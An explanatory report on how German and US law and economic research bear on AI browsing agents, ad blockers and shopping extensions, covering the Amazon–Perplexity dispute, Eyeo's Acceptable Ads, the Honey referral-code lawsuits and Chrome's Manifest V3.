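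When Perplexity runs the model for its users, it resembles Cablevision's recording service, since it carries out what customers request. Amazon says Perplexity also released a new version of Comet within a day to get past Amazon's block, which looks more like what RMG did. German judges drew a similar distinction when they said that technical measures against publishers' lock-outs would probably point to unfair obstruction by a dominant company. In both the United States and Germany, a software maker seems to take a greater legal risk when it helps users get past a site's block than when it helps them ignore advertisements.

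ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one that "accesses" a website. EFF reads the ruling as finding that Perplexity lacked such control even though it used information from customers' accounts to instruct the assistant.

### Five cases

The likely results for an agent's maker differ considerably from one task to another:

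| What the agent does | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hides sponsored listings | Probably lawful, with a copyright question pending | Probably lawful, unless the maker is hiding a competitor's products |
| Summarizes a free article | Probably lawful if the wording is new | No hacking claim is likely, but copyright is unsettled |
| Summarizes an article the user pays for | Uncertain | A hacking claim is weak against a local agent; contract and copyright are open |
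| Logs in to a shop from the cloud | Uncertain | Risky once the shop has told the maker to stop |
| Continues after a refusal | Risky if it defeats a technical block | A local agent is fairly safe from the CFAA in western states, but not from other claims |

### Hiding sponsored listings

A customer who asks an agent to leave paid results out of a search for batteries wants what Adblock Plus users want, so Germany's 2018 ruling fits this case closely. A shop is less sympathetic than a free newspaper because it earns money from sales as well as ads. If an agent became dominant and charged shops to keep their listings visible, the German antitrust rulings of 2019 would be relevant.

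The pending German copyright case could affect agents differently depending on how they work. An agent that removes listings from the page in the browser's memory would face the same claim as Adblock Plus. An agent that reads a screenshot and lists the products in its chat box doesn't alter the page's code, so Axel Springer's argument about altering a program wouldn't apply.

In the United States, the immunity for filtering tools would probably protect a browsing agent's maker if it had no shop of its own to favor. But a court would still have to decide whether a customer's dislike of a sponsored listing makes it "otherwise objectionable."

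### Summarizing a free article

The ad-blocker rulings give very little guidance on summaries, because a summary may replace the publisher's article, while someone using an ad blocker still reads it. Axel Springer had consented to page loading by making its pages freely available, so it lost its claim that loading a page makes an unlawful copy. That consent doesn't necessarily cover every later use of the text.

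A better German precedent is the *Perlentaucher* litigation, in which two newspapers sued a culture website that summarized their book reviews. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2010 that copyright generally allows people to describe a text's content in their own words, but that a summary can infringe if it copies too many of the original's distinctive phrases. An agent that writes a plain summary for one reader would probably not infringe, though it might if it repeated a columnist's most distinctive phrases.

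American publishers would have trouble winning a hacking claim over a page that anyone can open. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss publishers' claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere copied too much of their articles' expression, but did not decide whether the claim was correct. A summary made at one reader's request might have a better fair-use defense than summaries offered to everyone, although the reader may skip the publisher's page in both cases.

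### Summarizing an article the user pays for

The German court said publishers could protect themselves by charging for content. In this case the subscriber has paid the publisher's charge, so it would be hard to argue that asking for a shorter version is unfair to the publisher. Few people would object if a human assistant wrote it.

The publisher has a better argument about the copy sent to the agent's maker. Consent based on free availability doesn't cover an article behind a paywall, and the subscription terms may forbid sharing it. A court might tolerate a copy that the maker deletes after producing the summary. But the ad-blocker rulings wouldn't protect a maker that kept the article and used it to answer questions from people who hadn't subscribed, because the publisher could then lose the subscriptions the German judges expected it to rely on.

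In the western United States, the Perplexity ruling suggests that when a local agent opens the article, the subscriber enters the site, not the agent's maker. That would make it harder for the News/Media Alliance to argue that subscribers can't pass on their access. It wouldn't defeat a copyright claim over the maker's copy or a contract claim against the subscriber, and ZwillGen lists both among the claims that may still succeed.

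### A cloud agent logging in to a shop

When a cloud agent buys the $9 batteries, its maker's computer communicates directly with the shop. Cooley warns that this could lead a court to find that the maker accessed the site. The customer's permission might protect the maker at first, but under *Power Ventures* it wouldn't be enough once the shop had told the maker in writing to stop. The maker could cite *Cablevision* to argue that the customer was still the one acting, though that was a copyright case from a different appeals court.

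A customer could order the same batteries through an agent running on a laptop or in a data center, but its maker might face a hacking claim only if the agent ran in the data center. Under Rescorla's argument, this difference is hard to defend because the customer wants the same thing either way.

German law may be more favorable, though the best evidence is a case about airline tickets. In April 2014, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a travel portal that automatically searched an airline's website and arranged bookings for customers (I ZR 224/12). The airline's terms forbade this, and the airline wanted customers to see its advertising and offers of extra services. The court found no unfair obstruction, reasoning that the portal made prices easier to compare and that the airline's wish for direct visits didn't outweigh this benefit.

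The portal's activities resemble a cloud agent's more closely than ad blocking does. But anyone could search the airline's flights, whereas a cloud agent enters an existing customer's account. The German courts left open the question of a virtual house right, which would matter much more for that kind of access.

### Continuing after the site refuses

A site can refuse an agent through its terms, a letter to the maker, or a technical block, and Amazon used all three against Comet. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that neither of Amazon's CFAA claims appears to survive *Van Buren*, because the statute wasn't designed for violations that are essentially breaches of contract.

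The Ninth Circuit instead decided that Perplexity didn't enter Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to decide whether Perplexity had permission. The ruling therefore protects a local agent that continues after a refusal, but it doesn't establish that Amazon's refusal had no legal effect. If Amazon shows with new evidence that Perplexity did enter its computers, the letter and the block will matter again.

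*RMG* gives some support to Amazon's possible claim under copyright law's ban on circumvention, because the court treated the CAPTCHA that Ticketmaster used to keep out software as a protection measure.

German judges have treated written terms and technical barriers differently. In the airline case, the portal had ticked a box accepting the terms that banned its conduct, and the court said ignoring those terms wasn't the same as overcoming a technical barrier. A German shop would therefore have a better claim against an agent that evaded its block than against one that only ignored its terms. The ad-blocker rulings support this distinction, since they don't protect software that defeats a lock-out.

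Meta's Muse could become the next test. Amazon has blocked it and, according to Constantin, accuses it of scraping account data. If Meta gets around the block, a court may have to decide whether it was free to do so. If Meta accepts the block, its users can't shop at Amazon through Muse, and neither the German nor the American ad-blocker rulings give them a way to make Amazon lift it.

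## Who pays for websites when software skips the advertising

*Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?* (Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan, 2017) presented evidence that ad blocking was damaging many free, advertising-funded sites. A year later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that ad blockers hadn't made such sites impossible.

A hypothetical news site has 1,000 readers a day, and advertisers pay it 2 cents for each, so it earns $20 a day. If 300 readers block advertisements, it earns $14. If another 300 send a browsing agent that shows them no advertisements, it earns $8, although just as many people are using its articles.

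The example assumes that everyone who blocks advertisements would otherwise have looked at them. Forbes once locked out a test group of visitors who used ad blockers, and 58% of them left rather than turn the software off, according to Shiller and colleagues. If the 300 readers left at the same rate, a lock-out would recover 126 of them and $2.52 a day, not $6. The loss from agents is also uncertain, because advertisers may still pay for advertisements that a local agent loads.

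### What happened to sites whose visitors blocked ads

Shiller and colleagues studied 2,574 websites that had used PageFair's software to count visitors with ad blockers. They compared each site's share of such visitors with the change in its traffic rank between June 2013 and April 2016, a period in which ad blocking went from rare to common. PageFair sells publishers technology for getting advertisements past blockers, so it had an interest in the result, and Ryan, one of Shiller's colleagues on the study, worked there. The company could check the paper for accuracy but didn't control the findings.

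Each additional percentage point of visitors who blocked ads worsened a site's rank by about 0.6% over the 35 months. The economists estimate that this meant about 0.67% fewer visits. They combine the two ways a site loses money in one formula, where P is the share of visitors who block ads:

remaining revenue = (1 − P) × (1 − 0.67P)

The first part removes visitors who see no advertisements, and the second removes those who stop coming, presumably because the site has less money to spend on content and gets worse. When 12% of visitors block ads, which the economists treat as average, visits fall by about 8% and revenue by nearly 20%. In the invented example, 300 blockers would eventually leave the site with about $11.20 instead of $14, though few sites in the study had that many.

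A declining site might also drive its visitors to install ad blockers, which would produce the same pattern. The economists think this is unlikely because people usually install a blocker for every site at once. They also found that the sites that would later have the most ad blocking were gaining traffic during the first seven months, when blocking was still fairly rare, and began to lose it only afterward. Because blocking is much more common in some countries than in others, they ran another test based on where each site's visitors came from, which gave larger but less precise estimates.

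The claim about quality is the weakest part of the 2017 paper's argument, because the economists inferred quality from traffic. They later found that affected sites also provided less content over time, which supports their explanation.

The damage was uneven, with no statistically significant effect on rank among the fifth of sites with the most traffic. Large sites often sell some advertising directly, guaranteeing a fixed number of views at about five times the auction price. If a few visitors block ads, such a site can still deliver those views and loses only the cheaper ones it would have sold at auction. A large publisher like Axel Springer may therefore have faced less risk from ad blocking than small sites that couldn't afford to sue.

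### Why people who block ads read more

*How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?* (Yan, Miller and Skiera, 2022), a study of individual readers, seems at first to contradict these results. It followed 79,856 registered users of a leading European newspaper's website for 16 weeks in 2015, when all its articles were free, and compared 6,366 people who started using an ad blocker with 38,270 who didn't. Those who started read between 21.0% and 43.2% more articles, on a wider range of subjects. They visited more often but didn't view more pages per visit.

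To check whether keen readers were simply more likely to install ad blockers, Yan and colleagues also compared people who adopted a blocker early with people who adopted one two weeks later, and looked at users who stopped using theirs.

Both studies can be right, because sixteen weeks is too short for lost advertising revenue to change what a newspaper can publish, and Shiller and colleagues also found that traffic rose at first. Ad blocking makes a site more pleasant to use immediately, while the harm from lost revenue comes later and affects every reader. The newspaper also earned no ordinary advertising revenue from the extra articles that people read with their blockers on.

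Advertising may lead people to buy more but leave them less satisfied with what they buy. In the article *Frontiers*, Todri (2022) concluded that people who install an ad blocker buy less online and search less widely. According to ARF, an advertising research organization, the data covered more than 90,000 American shoppers between 2015 and 2018. In *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, a preliminary draft, Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024) found that when they had people remove their ad blockers, those people became less satisfied with their recent purchases.

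Blocking ads could also raise prices. *Ad Blocking, Whitelisting, and Advertiser Competition*, a theoretical paper, describes how a blocker can reduce competition between sellers by keeping customers from seeing rival offers. A browsing agent might have the opposite effect. If it compares every pack of batteries on sale, its user can find a $9 pack without seeing an advertisement, and the seller of a $14 pack has more reason to cut its price.

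### How a site might respond

Economic theory explains why one person's ad blocker can affect other people. Anderson and Gans (2010), in *Platform Siphoning*, treat advertisements as a price that viewers pay for free content. Someone buys a device or program that removes them if

annoyance per advertisement × number of advertisements > cost of the blocker

The people who dislike advertising most are the first to install a blocker. The site had limited its advertising to avoid losing them, and the people who remain mind it less, so the site shows more. That pushes some of the remaining viewers to install a blocker too, and the site adds still more advertisements for the rest. Anderson and Gans prove that in their model this spiral stops before everyone has a blocker, but the site always ends up with lower profits.

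They also find that the first few people to adopt ad blockers reduce the combined welfare of viewers, advertisers and the site. This result applies only when blockers are just beginning to spread, and it depends on a particular assumption about advertisers' demand. If some people hate advertising so much that they never visited the site before, a blocker lets them visit without making anyone worse off.

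How much advertising a site shows also depends on when people decide to avoid it. In the main model, people commit to a blocker before the site decides how much advertising to show. When people can decide each time whether to avoid advertisements, as television viewers do by leaving the room, the site shows fewer to keep their attention. A browsing agent could fit either version. Using an agent for everything is like committing to a blocker, but using it only on sites with unbearable advertising gives those sites a reason to show less.

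Despotakis, Ravi and Srinivasan (2021), in *The Beneficial Effects of Ad Blockers*, show that blocking can even help websites when two of them compete for the same readers. If both sites ban ad blockers, neither can show many advertisements, because the readers who hate them would go to the other site. If both allow blockers, these readers see none, and the sites can show more to everybody else. Kuo (2022), in slides that work through the model, gives formulas that amount to this:

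advertisements per reader = 1 ÷ average annoyance per advertisement among those who see them

Suppose half the readers use blockers and rate the annoyance of an advertisement at 0.2, while the others rate it at 0.05. If both sites ban blockers, the average annoyance is 0.125 and each reader sees 8 advertisements. If both allow them, readers without blockers see 20 and the rest see none. That averages 10 per reader, so the sites show a quarter more advertising in total. Readers without blockers are worse off, but those with blockers gain more than the others lose.

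The most encouraging model for publishers works only if the people who skip advertisements are mostly the ones who hate them. That is plausible for ad blockers, which people install to avoid advertisements. But many people will send an agent to a news site just to save time, and they may be the readers who never minded the advertisements. A site that lost them would lose its most profitable readers, and the remaining readers might not tolerate more advertising. The model therefore probably applies less well to browsing agents than to ad blockers.

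Gritckevich, Katona and Sarvary, in *Ad Blocking*, reach a gloomier conclusion because they treat the ad blocker's maker as a company with its own interests. In their model, which Gritckevich (2021), in *Essays on Digital Advertising*, sets out in full, a reader without a blocker gets

benefit = (interest in quality × quality) − (dislike of advertising × amount of advertising)

The publisher first decides how much to spend on quality. The blocker's maker then limits the advertising its users see and charges the publisher for letting the rest through. In the basic version of the model, the maker can take everything the publisher would have earned from those users. The publisher expects this and spends less on quality, which makes the site worse for users with blockers and those without.

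Some readers always gain from ad blockers, especially those who strongly dislike advertising and find blockers easy to install. But readers as a whole lose unless they are very similar. If they all dislike advertising equally, for example, they gain overall only if the least interested reader cares at least 80% as much about quality as the most interested one, and if installing a blocker is enough trouble that many people don't bother. They gain because a publisher with nearly identical readers can load its pages with so much advertising that visiting is barely worthwhile, which leaves readers little to lose if quality falls.

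Gritckevich also considers a blocker whose maker charges users instead of publishers. When readers differ widely, this harms quality and readers less than charging publishers does, but readers as a whole would still be better off with no blocker. A subscription may therefore keep an agent serving its user's interests without making up for publishers' lost advertising revenue.

### Fewer clicks from AI summaries

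AI summaries in search results have already reduced the number of people who reach publishers' pages. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to the results page, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of the visits with a summary.

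Google tends to show summaries for questions, some of which people could have settled from the results page anyway, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. Visits to news sites from Google search also fell by about a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. That decline also reflects other changes during the year, such as those in Google's ranking of news sites and in readers' habits.

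Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for browsing agents. The number of pages that AI tools request for their users has grown rapidly, but it doesn't measure how many human visits those requests replaced, because a person might have read only a few of the pages an agent opened, or none. It also doesn't show whether anyone paid for the advertisements on those pages.

Researchers could test this by giving an agent to a random half of a group of volunteers and recording which sites everyone visited and which advertisements they saw. Until someone does, the final $6 loss in the example of 1,000 readers remains an assumption. Results for AI summaries can't replace this experiment, because a summary answers a question before anyone opens the publisher's page, whereas an agent has to open it.

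### What Amazon could lose

Amazon's advertising business brought in about $56 billion in 2024, and PPC Land has since put it at $69 billion a year. A large part of this comes from sponsored listings, which sellers generally pay for by the click. Amazon also sells advertising in its video service and on other companies' sites, and that revenue doesn't depend on people looking at the store.

When an agent buys the $9 batteries instead of the sponsored $14 pack, Amazon loses only the fee for a click on the ad. A newspaper may earn nothing when an agent summarizes its article, so agents do relatively more harm to newspapers, even though Amazon has far more total advertising revenue at risk.

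Amazon could make up for lost advertising revenue by charging sellers more per sale, and they might then raise the price of the $9 pack. But sellers who no longer had to buy a good position could afford to charge less. Customers' gains would depend on how much of that saving Amazon let sellers keep. Nobody has published an estimate of how much advertising revenue agents have cost Amazon.

### Why each user's choice can hurt the others

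Suppose the news site with 1,000 readers costs $10 a day to run. Ad blockers leave it with $14, so it stays open, but agents leave it with $8, so it closes. If skipping the advertisements is worth 1 cent a day to each of the 600 people who do it, together they gain $6 a day. If the articles are worth 5 cents a day to each of the 1,000 readers, they lose $50 a day when the site closes. None of the 600 could have saved it alone, because each would have brought in only 2 cents a day by looking at the advertisements again.

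Shiller and colleagues call this an "ad blocker's dilemma", but they also give reasons not to assume the worst. When income from recorded music collapsed, the quantity and apparent quality of new music didn't fall, because making it had become cheaper. The $50 figure is also too high if readers can find similar articles elsewhere, though less so if those other sites are losing money for the same reason.

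Publishers helped create the problem too. Ken Fisher, the founder of the technology site Ars Technica, said most people who blocked ads there did so because other sites had irritated them. A site that fills its pages with pop-ups keeps the extra revenue, but when those pop-ups drive readers to install blockers, every site loses money.

A loyal agent can't solve the problem of funding websites for its user. If it displayed advertisements to help fund a site, its user would put up with all the annoyance for a tiny part of the benefit, and could easily switch to an agent that didn't. Users might reasonably prefer a rule that made every agent contribute, even though each of them would rather be the exception. This supports payment per visit or another arrangement that covers all agents, but it doesn't give an agent's maker a reason to quietly overrule its users.

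### What might replace the advertising

Publishers could charge readers directly, as the German court suggested. American newspapers earned $3.49 billion from digital advertising in 2013 and only about $0.75 billion from digital subscriptions, according to Shiller and colleagues. Well-known newspapers have sold many more subscriptions since then, but a reader who visits forty sites a month won't subscribe to all of them. Shiller and colleagues also cite research that found traffic fell by 51% when media sites introduced paywalls.

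Anderson and Gans doubt that charging makes sense when ad blockers are just starting to spread, because the site in their model then earns more by lowering its fee and adding advertisements. Once most people block ads, the site does better with higher fees and fewer advertisements. If browsing agents spread quickly, publishers could reach that point sooner than they did with ad blockers.

Experiments on Facebook suggest that users resist fees far more than advertisements. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that recruited 1,810 American users and hid most advertisements from some of them. Those users saw 82% fewer advertisements but spent only 6% more time on Facebook. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a nine-year experiment in which a random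 0.5% of users saw no advertisements. That experiment also showed that the amount of advertising has little effect on how long people stay.

In simulations based on their experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that advertising earned Facebook about as much as subscriptions would, and left users better off. When the simulated users could choose, about 17% paid to avoid advertisements. But the simulations hold the quality of Facebook's content constant, and people stay on Facebook partly because their friends are there. News sites don't have that advantage, and the European newspaper's readers responded much more strongly when the advertisements disappeared.

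People who block ads may be better customers than publishers assume. The American Marketing Association's *Ad Blockers Are an Opportunity, Not a Threat* summarizes research in which they were more likely than others to pay for ad-free content. It recommends offering them an ad-free version instead of making them turn off their blockers. The same offer might appeal to people who use agents, if paying also gave their agents access.

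Publishers can also earn money by licensing their work. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times, reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year, to use its articles in AI products. A publisher of that size can negotiate, and an AI company has a reason to want its name. The owner of a small recipe site has neither the bargaining power nor the well-known name. Ad blocking also hurt small sites most between 2013 and 2016.

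Less intrusive advertising has worked better with human readers. Kuo cites survey figures in which 77% of people with ad blockers said they were willing to see some advertisements, while 74% said they left sites that locked them out. Publishers could win some of these readers back with fewer, less intrusive advertisements. But that would not help with pages that only an agent reads, because the user sees the agent's answer instead. An advertisement in that answer would earn money for the agent's maker, who might share none of it with the site.

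## How ad blockers and shopping extensions came to be paid by the other side

Adblock Plus is free for users. In 2011 its maker, Eyeo, began letting some advertisements through under a program called Acceptable Ads, and it charges the larger companies that benefit.

### What the whitelist lets through

Eyeo judges ads mostly by their appearance. The current Acceptable Ads standard requires ads to carry a label such as "advertisement" and leave enough room for the article. On a computer, the ads visible when a page opens may fill up to 15% of the window in total, and those further down up to 25%. On a phone, ads may fill up to half the visible page. The standard forbids pop-ups, video that plays automatically and nearly all animation. Advertisers can't pay for an exemption.

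The criteria allow search advertisements to be larger than others, so the sponsored $14 batteries would probably pass if the shop labeled the listing clearly. The criteria don't cover whether the pack is a good buy or whether the advertiser tracks the people who see the listing. In *Acceptable Ads explained*, a post on the Adblock Plus blog, Williams (2016) told a reader worried about tracking that Eyeo had concentrated on format because most people blocked advertisements for being annoying in format. Users who also wanted privacy could switch on a separate filter list.

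The whitelist grew from 9 exceptions in 2011 to more than 5,900 by spring 2015, according to the study *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements*. By then, the exceptions affected 59% of the 5,000 most popular websites. The program also allowed advertisements on 2.6 million parked domains, which are registered web addresses with no real site behind them. Eyeo's defense of whitelisting, that it keeps websites funded, hardly applies to these domains.

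### Who pays Eyeo

In February 2015 the Financial Times found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the advertising company Taboola were paying to get their ads past Adblock Plus, according to Engadget's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft escape Adblock Plus, for a price* (2015). Fortune (2015) reported that about 70 companies were paying by September.

Meyer (2016), in *Major Ad-Blocker Suffers Defeat Over Business Model*, reported that sites paid the usual 30% fee only above a threshold of 10 million ad views a month. Williams explained that Eyeo counts only the extra views from whitelisting. If 5% of a site's visitors block ads, the site therefore needs 200 million total ad views a month before it has to pay. Adblock Plus still lists the same threshold and percentage, and says about 90% of participants get free licenses.

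Suppose whitelisting gives a large news site 20 million more ad views a month, worth $1 per thousand. The site earns an extra $20,000, and Eyeo normally takes $6,000 of it. If a tenth of the Adblock Plus users who visit the site turned the exceptions off, Eyeo would lose about $600 a month from this site.

Eyeo later moved further into advertising. In September 2016 it offered publishers a platform that supplied acceptable advertisements directly to their pages, according to Fortune (2016). In 2022 Eyeo, which already owned a leading ad blocker, bought Blockthrough, which sells publishers a way to recover revenue they lose to ad blocking.

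### The dispute over the default setting

Adblock Plus has the exceptions on by default. Williams defended this as a middle way that supports publishers and rewards them for less intrusive advertising. He pointed out that users can turn the exceptions off. Some readers of the post agreed, including one who preferred a few acceptable advertisements to paying for websites. Another asked whether Eyeo could serve both users and advertisers. Williams replied that Eyeo wanted a compromise, but "our ultimate service comes first to users".

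Critics say Eyeo sells access to those users. John Whittingdale, a former British culture secretary, called the whitelist a "protection racket", according to Digiday's *Untangling the AdBlock Plus whitelist*. That is too harsh in one respect, since most participants pay nothing and those who pay must still meet the criteria. But Eyeo does charge for removing an obstacle it created. The German judges observed this when they left open whether its fees broke antitrust law.

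The German judges noted that nearly all users keep the default settings, so the option to switch off the exceptions is a weaker defense than it sounds. Many users may be content with some advertising, but others may never have found the option. Eyeo could ask everyone to choose during installation, but it has little reason to, because it earns its fee only from users who leave the exceptions on.

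### How Honey earned commissions

Honey is a free browser extension that looks for coupon codes when someone is about to pay in an online shop. PayPal bought it for $4 billion in 2020. Honey earns money through referral commissions, a system that the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) describes in detail:

1. A YouTuber recommends a pack of batteries and gives viewers a link to the shop. The link contains a code that identifies the YouTuber.
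2. When a viewer clicks the link, the shop stores the code in a cookie in the viewer's browser.
3. If the viewer buys the batteries, the shop reads the code and pays the YouTuber a commission. For some products this can reach 40% of the price.
4. If the viewer clicks somebody else's referral link before paying, the new code replaces the old one and the YouTuber gets nothing.

In December 2024 another YouTuber, MegaLag, published a video accusing Honey of exploiting the last step, and a group of online creators sued PayPal within days. They allege that when a shopper responded to Honey's pop-up at checkout, the extension briefly opened a hidden tab that replaced the creator's code with Honey's own. They say this happened even when Honey found no coupon or the shopper only closed the pop-up.

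The companies that run referral programs have "stand-down" rules to prevent this, which require an extension to stay inactive if another marketer has already referred the shopper. The creators allege that Honey followed the rules only when it detected a likely tester. According to PPC Land (2026), the signs it checked included the age of the user's account, the number of cashback points in it, and whether the browser had visited a referral company's website, which ordinary shoppers rarely have a reason to do.

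### PayPal's answer and the creators' lawsuit

PayPal argued in court that the creators' losses came from the last-click rule, which it doesn't control, and that users had given Honey permission to act in their browsers. It also said many purchases wouldn't have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. In January 2026 it told a trade publication that the code behind the stand-down problem was written before it bought Honey, had affected less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic and was no longer active. MegaLag disputes this. He says PayPal rebuilt the system in 2021 and kept its rules on servers, where it could change at any time which shoppers they covered, so the percentage depends on when PayPal measured it.

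Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the creators' case in November 2025 because they hadn't shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions. They filed again, citing contract terms and two test purchases made through one creator's link to Dell. The creator received a commission for the first purchase but not for the second, when the buyer used Honey. On June 22, 2026, Freeman allowed every claim to proceed, though PayPal may still win. PMA's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal* (2025), which the marketing trade body has since updated, gives a tentative trial date in late 2027.

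Some of the surviving claims are under the CFAA, which Amazon also invoked against Perplexity, but here the computers belong to the shoppers. Freeman accepted for now that shoppers may never have given Honey access to the creators' codes, partly because the creators say shoppers have no authority to overwrite them. That argument could go too far, because people can delete cookies from their own browsers whenever they like, and an ad blocker that did it for them shouldn't need a marketer's consent. The creators' better argument is that nobody who closed a pop-up was asking Honey to claim a commission. In March a New York court had dismissed similar hacking claims against another coupon extension, RetailMeNot, because shoppers chose to use it during the purchase.

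### Whether shops could withhold the better coupons

Replacing a referral code costs the creator money but doesn't change what the shopper pays. Shoppers have more at stake in the allegation that Honey promised them the best discounts while letting its partner shops decide which codes they saw. British users sued, citing Honey's instructions for shops and advertising phrases such as "best discount codes". Black (2026), in *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims*, reports that Judge Casey Pitts dismissed their case for good on June 15, 2026.

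Pitts found that the users had received some benefit from their purchases and were seeking Honey's commissions, which were not what they had lost. He didn't decide whether Honey had withheld better coupons from them. A similar consumer case, *White v. PayPal*, was still pending in June.

Shops may have had another reason to work with Honey. PPC Land describes accusations that it collected private discount codes, such as those for employees or veterans, when shoppers typed them in at checkout. A shop whose private codes had spread would have wanted control over what Honey displayed, much as publishers wanted Eyeo to unblock their ads.

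Three large referral companies penalized Honey in January 2026. Rakuten removed it, Impact.com suspended its account and Awin withheld payments. Rakuten let it return within four months, after Honey adopted software that checks for an earlier referral. By August, Honey had lost about 7,000 of its 35,000 partner shops.

Google had already changed its rules in 2025 to bar Chrome extensions from claiming commissions without giving the user some benefit. According to MegaLag, Honey then turned on cashback at nearly all its partner shops, often at rates between 0.1% and 1%, which would be one to nine cents on the $9 batteries. An extension can therefore follow Google's rule and still take a commission while giving the user very little.

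### How Google limited ad blockers in Chrome

Google controls Chrome's extension store, so it could set conditions for Honey, and it has the same power over ad blockers. Its newer technical rules for extensions, Manifest V3, changed how ad blockers work.

Under Manifest V2, Chrome's previous rules for extensions, an ad blocker's own code inspected each request before Chrome sent it and decided whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of filtering rules in advance and Chrome does the matching. Chrome limits these lists to 30,000 predefined rules for one extension and 330,000 for all the extensions in a browser, according to *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt. Google first set lower limits but raised them after ad blocker makers objected. Ad blockers also used to work continuously in the background, but Chrome can now suspend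 an extension's background work.

Google said the change would make Chrome safer, more private and possibly faster. An extension that can inspect and change every request can also steal data or insert its own advertisements, and some have done so. The case for speed is weaker, because earlier research found that ad blockers didn't significantly slow browsers. Still, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cite an analysis in which about 90% of the blocking rules in EasyList, a filter list used by ad blockers, went unused in typical browsing.

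But Manifest V3 didn't stop Honey. Chrome disabled Manifest V2 extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, and PayPal didn't turn off Honey's disputed code until January 2026.

The change did end the original uBlock Origin in Chrome. Its developer, Raymond Hill, never made a Manifest V3 version and offers a reduced program called uBlock Origin Lite instead. The Verge (2024) quoted him explaining that Lite would generally do worse against sites that fight ad blockers, because many filters can't be converted to the new format. Google replied that the leading ad blockers all had Manifest V3 versions. It removed the original from its store on August 31, 2026.

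### What the change did to blocking

Manifest V3 seems to have done little damage on ordinary pages. The Frankfurt researchers tested the old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock on 114 websites, visiting each site ten times. The average number of advertisements blocked per site differed by only 0.04 between the old and new versions. The new versions blocked slightly more trackers, but the difference could be due to chance. The new versions also left visible empty boxes more often.

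The researchers excluded sites that tried to stop ad blockers, which is where Hill expected Lite to struggle. They also used default settings and didn't test video advertising. Google can reasonably cite the experiment against the charge that it broke ad blocking, but the result doesn't address Hill's more specific complaint.

Google also influences which ads people see if they don't use an ad blocker. It helped found the Coalition for Better Ads, which published standards in 2017 defining unacceptable ad formats. Chrome later began filtering out ads that broke those standards, and did so for all its users. Gamba and colleagues note that neither consumer groups nor the volunteers who maintain filter lists had formal representation in the coalition. Google, the largest seller of this advertising, therefore gained considerable control over what counts as acceptable.

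### Free software and the companies that pay for it

Adblock Plus, Honey and Chrome are free, which helped each attract millions of users. Those users are valuable to the companies that the software is supposed to protect them from, or at least bargain with on their behalf. Advertisers want to reach people who block advertisements, and shops want control over their discounts. The software's makers can earn money by accommodating these companies, and so could the makers of browsing agents.

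Default settings make it easier for a maker to take money from the other side. If it charged users, it would have to persuade them that the arrangement was worthwhile, but users who pay nothing and rarely open the settings don't have to agree to anything. Adblock Plus at least lets users turn off the ads it allows and publishes its criteria for allowing them. Honey used a hidden tab, which its users couldn't turn off because they didn't know about it.

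The pattern fits Chrome less closely. Nobody is known to have paid Google to adopt Manifest V3, and Google had security reasons for it. But Google earns money from showing ads, and it decided how much power ad blockers would keep. Chrome had no setting to restore the old rules, so users who wanted them back had to switch browsers.

Adblock Plus still blocks most of what annoys people despite the payments, because Eyeo would have no audience to sell if users left. Competition therefore protects users from harms they can see, such as a page full of pop-ups, but much less from tracking or a missing coupon, which they are unlikely to notice.

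### Why uBlock Origin didn't displace the others

Hill's uBlock Origin has no whitelisting program and takes no money from advertisers. Its project page has no request for donations, only a suggestion that people who want to contribute think of the volunteers who maintain the filter lists. The extension also blocks trackers by default, using a list that Adblock Plus leaves switched off. In the Frankfurt experiment, uBlock blocked a median of about 34 trackers per site, roughly twice as many as Adblock Plus.

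Eyeo says that reviewing ads, advising participants and giving them technical support is too much work for volunteers. That is probably true, but most of this work exists only because Eyeo has a whitelist. An ad blocker without a whitelist mainly needs code and filter lists, and it runs on the user's own device, so each additional user costs its developer almost nothing.

By August 2024, uBlock Origin had come fairly close to catching up with Adblock Plus in desktop Chrome, with more than 34 million users compared with more than 45 million. Many Adblock Plus users had little reason to switch. Their program was older and well known, and the two removed similar numbers of advertisements in the Frankfurt tests. They differed most in how they handled trackers, which most people never see.

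Eyeo also gained mobile users whom uBlock Origin couldn't easily reach, since uBlock Origin is available on phones mainly through Firefox for Android. Eyeo's first major mobile partnership, in 2019, brought it a large audience. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide audience for Acceptable Ads above 400 million, with mobile users up 42% since 2023 and desktop users down 4%. Eyeo can bring in advertising revenue for phone and browser companies that include its software, while a developer who takes no money has little to offer them in return. Even so, AdExchanger reports that Eyeo has cut 40% of its staff and is turning from ad blockers toward tools for more private advertising.

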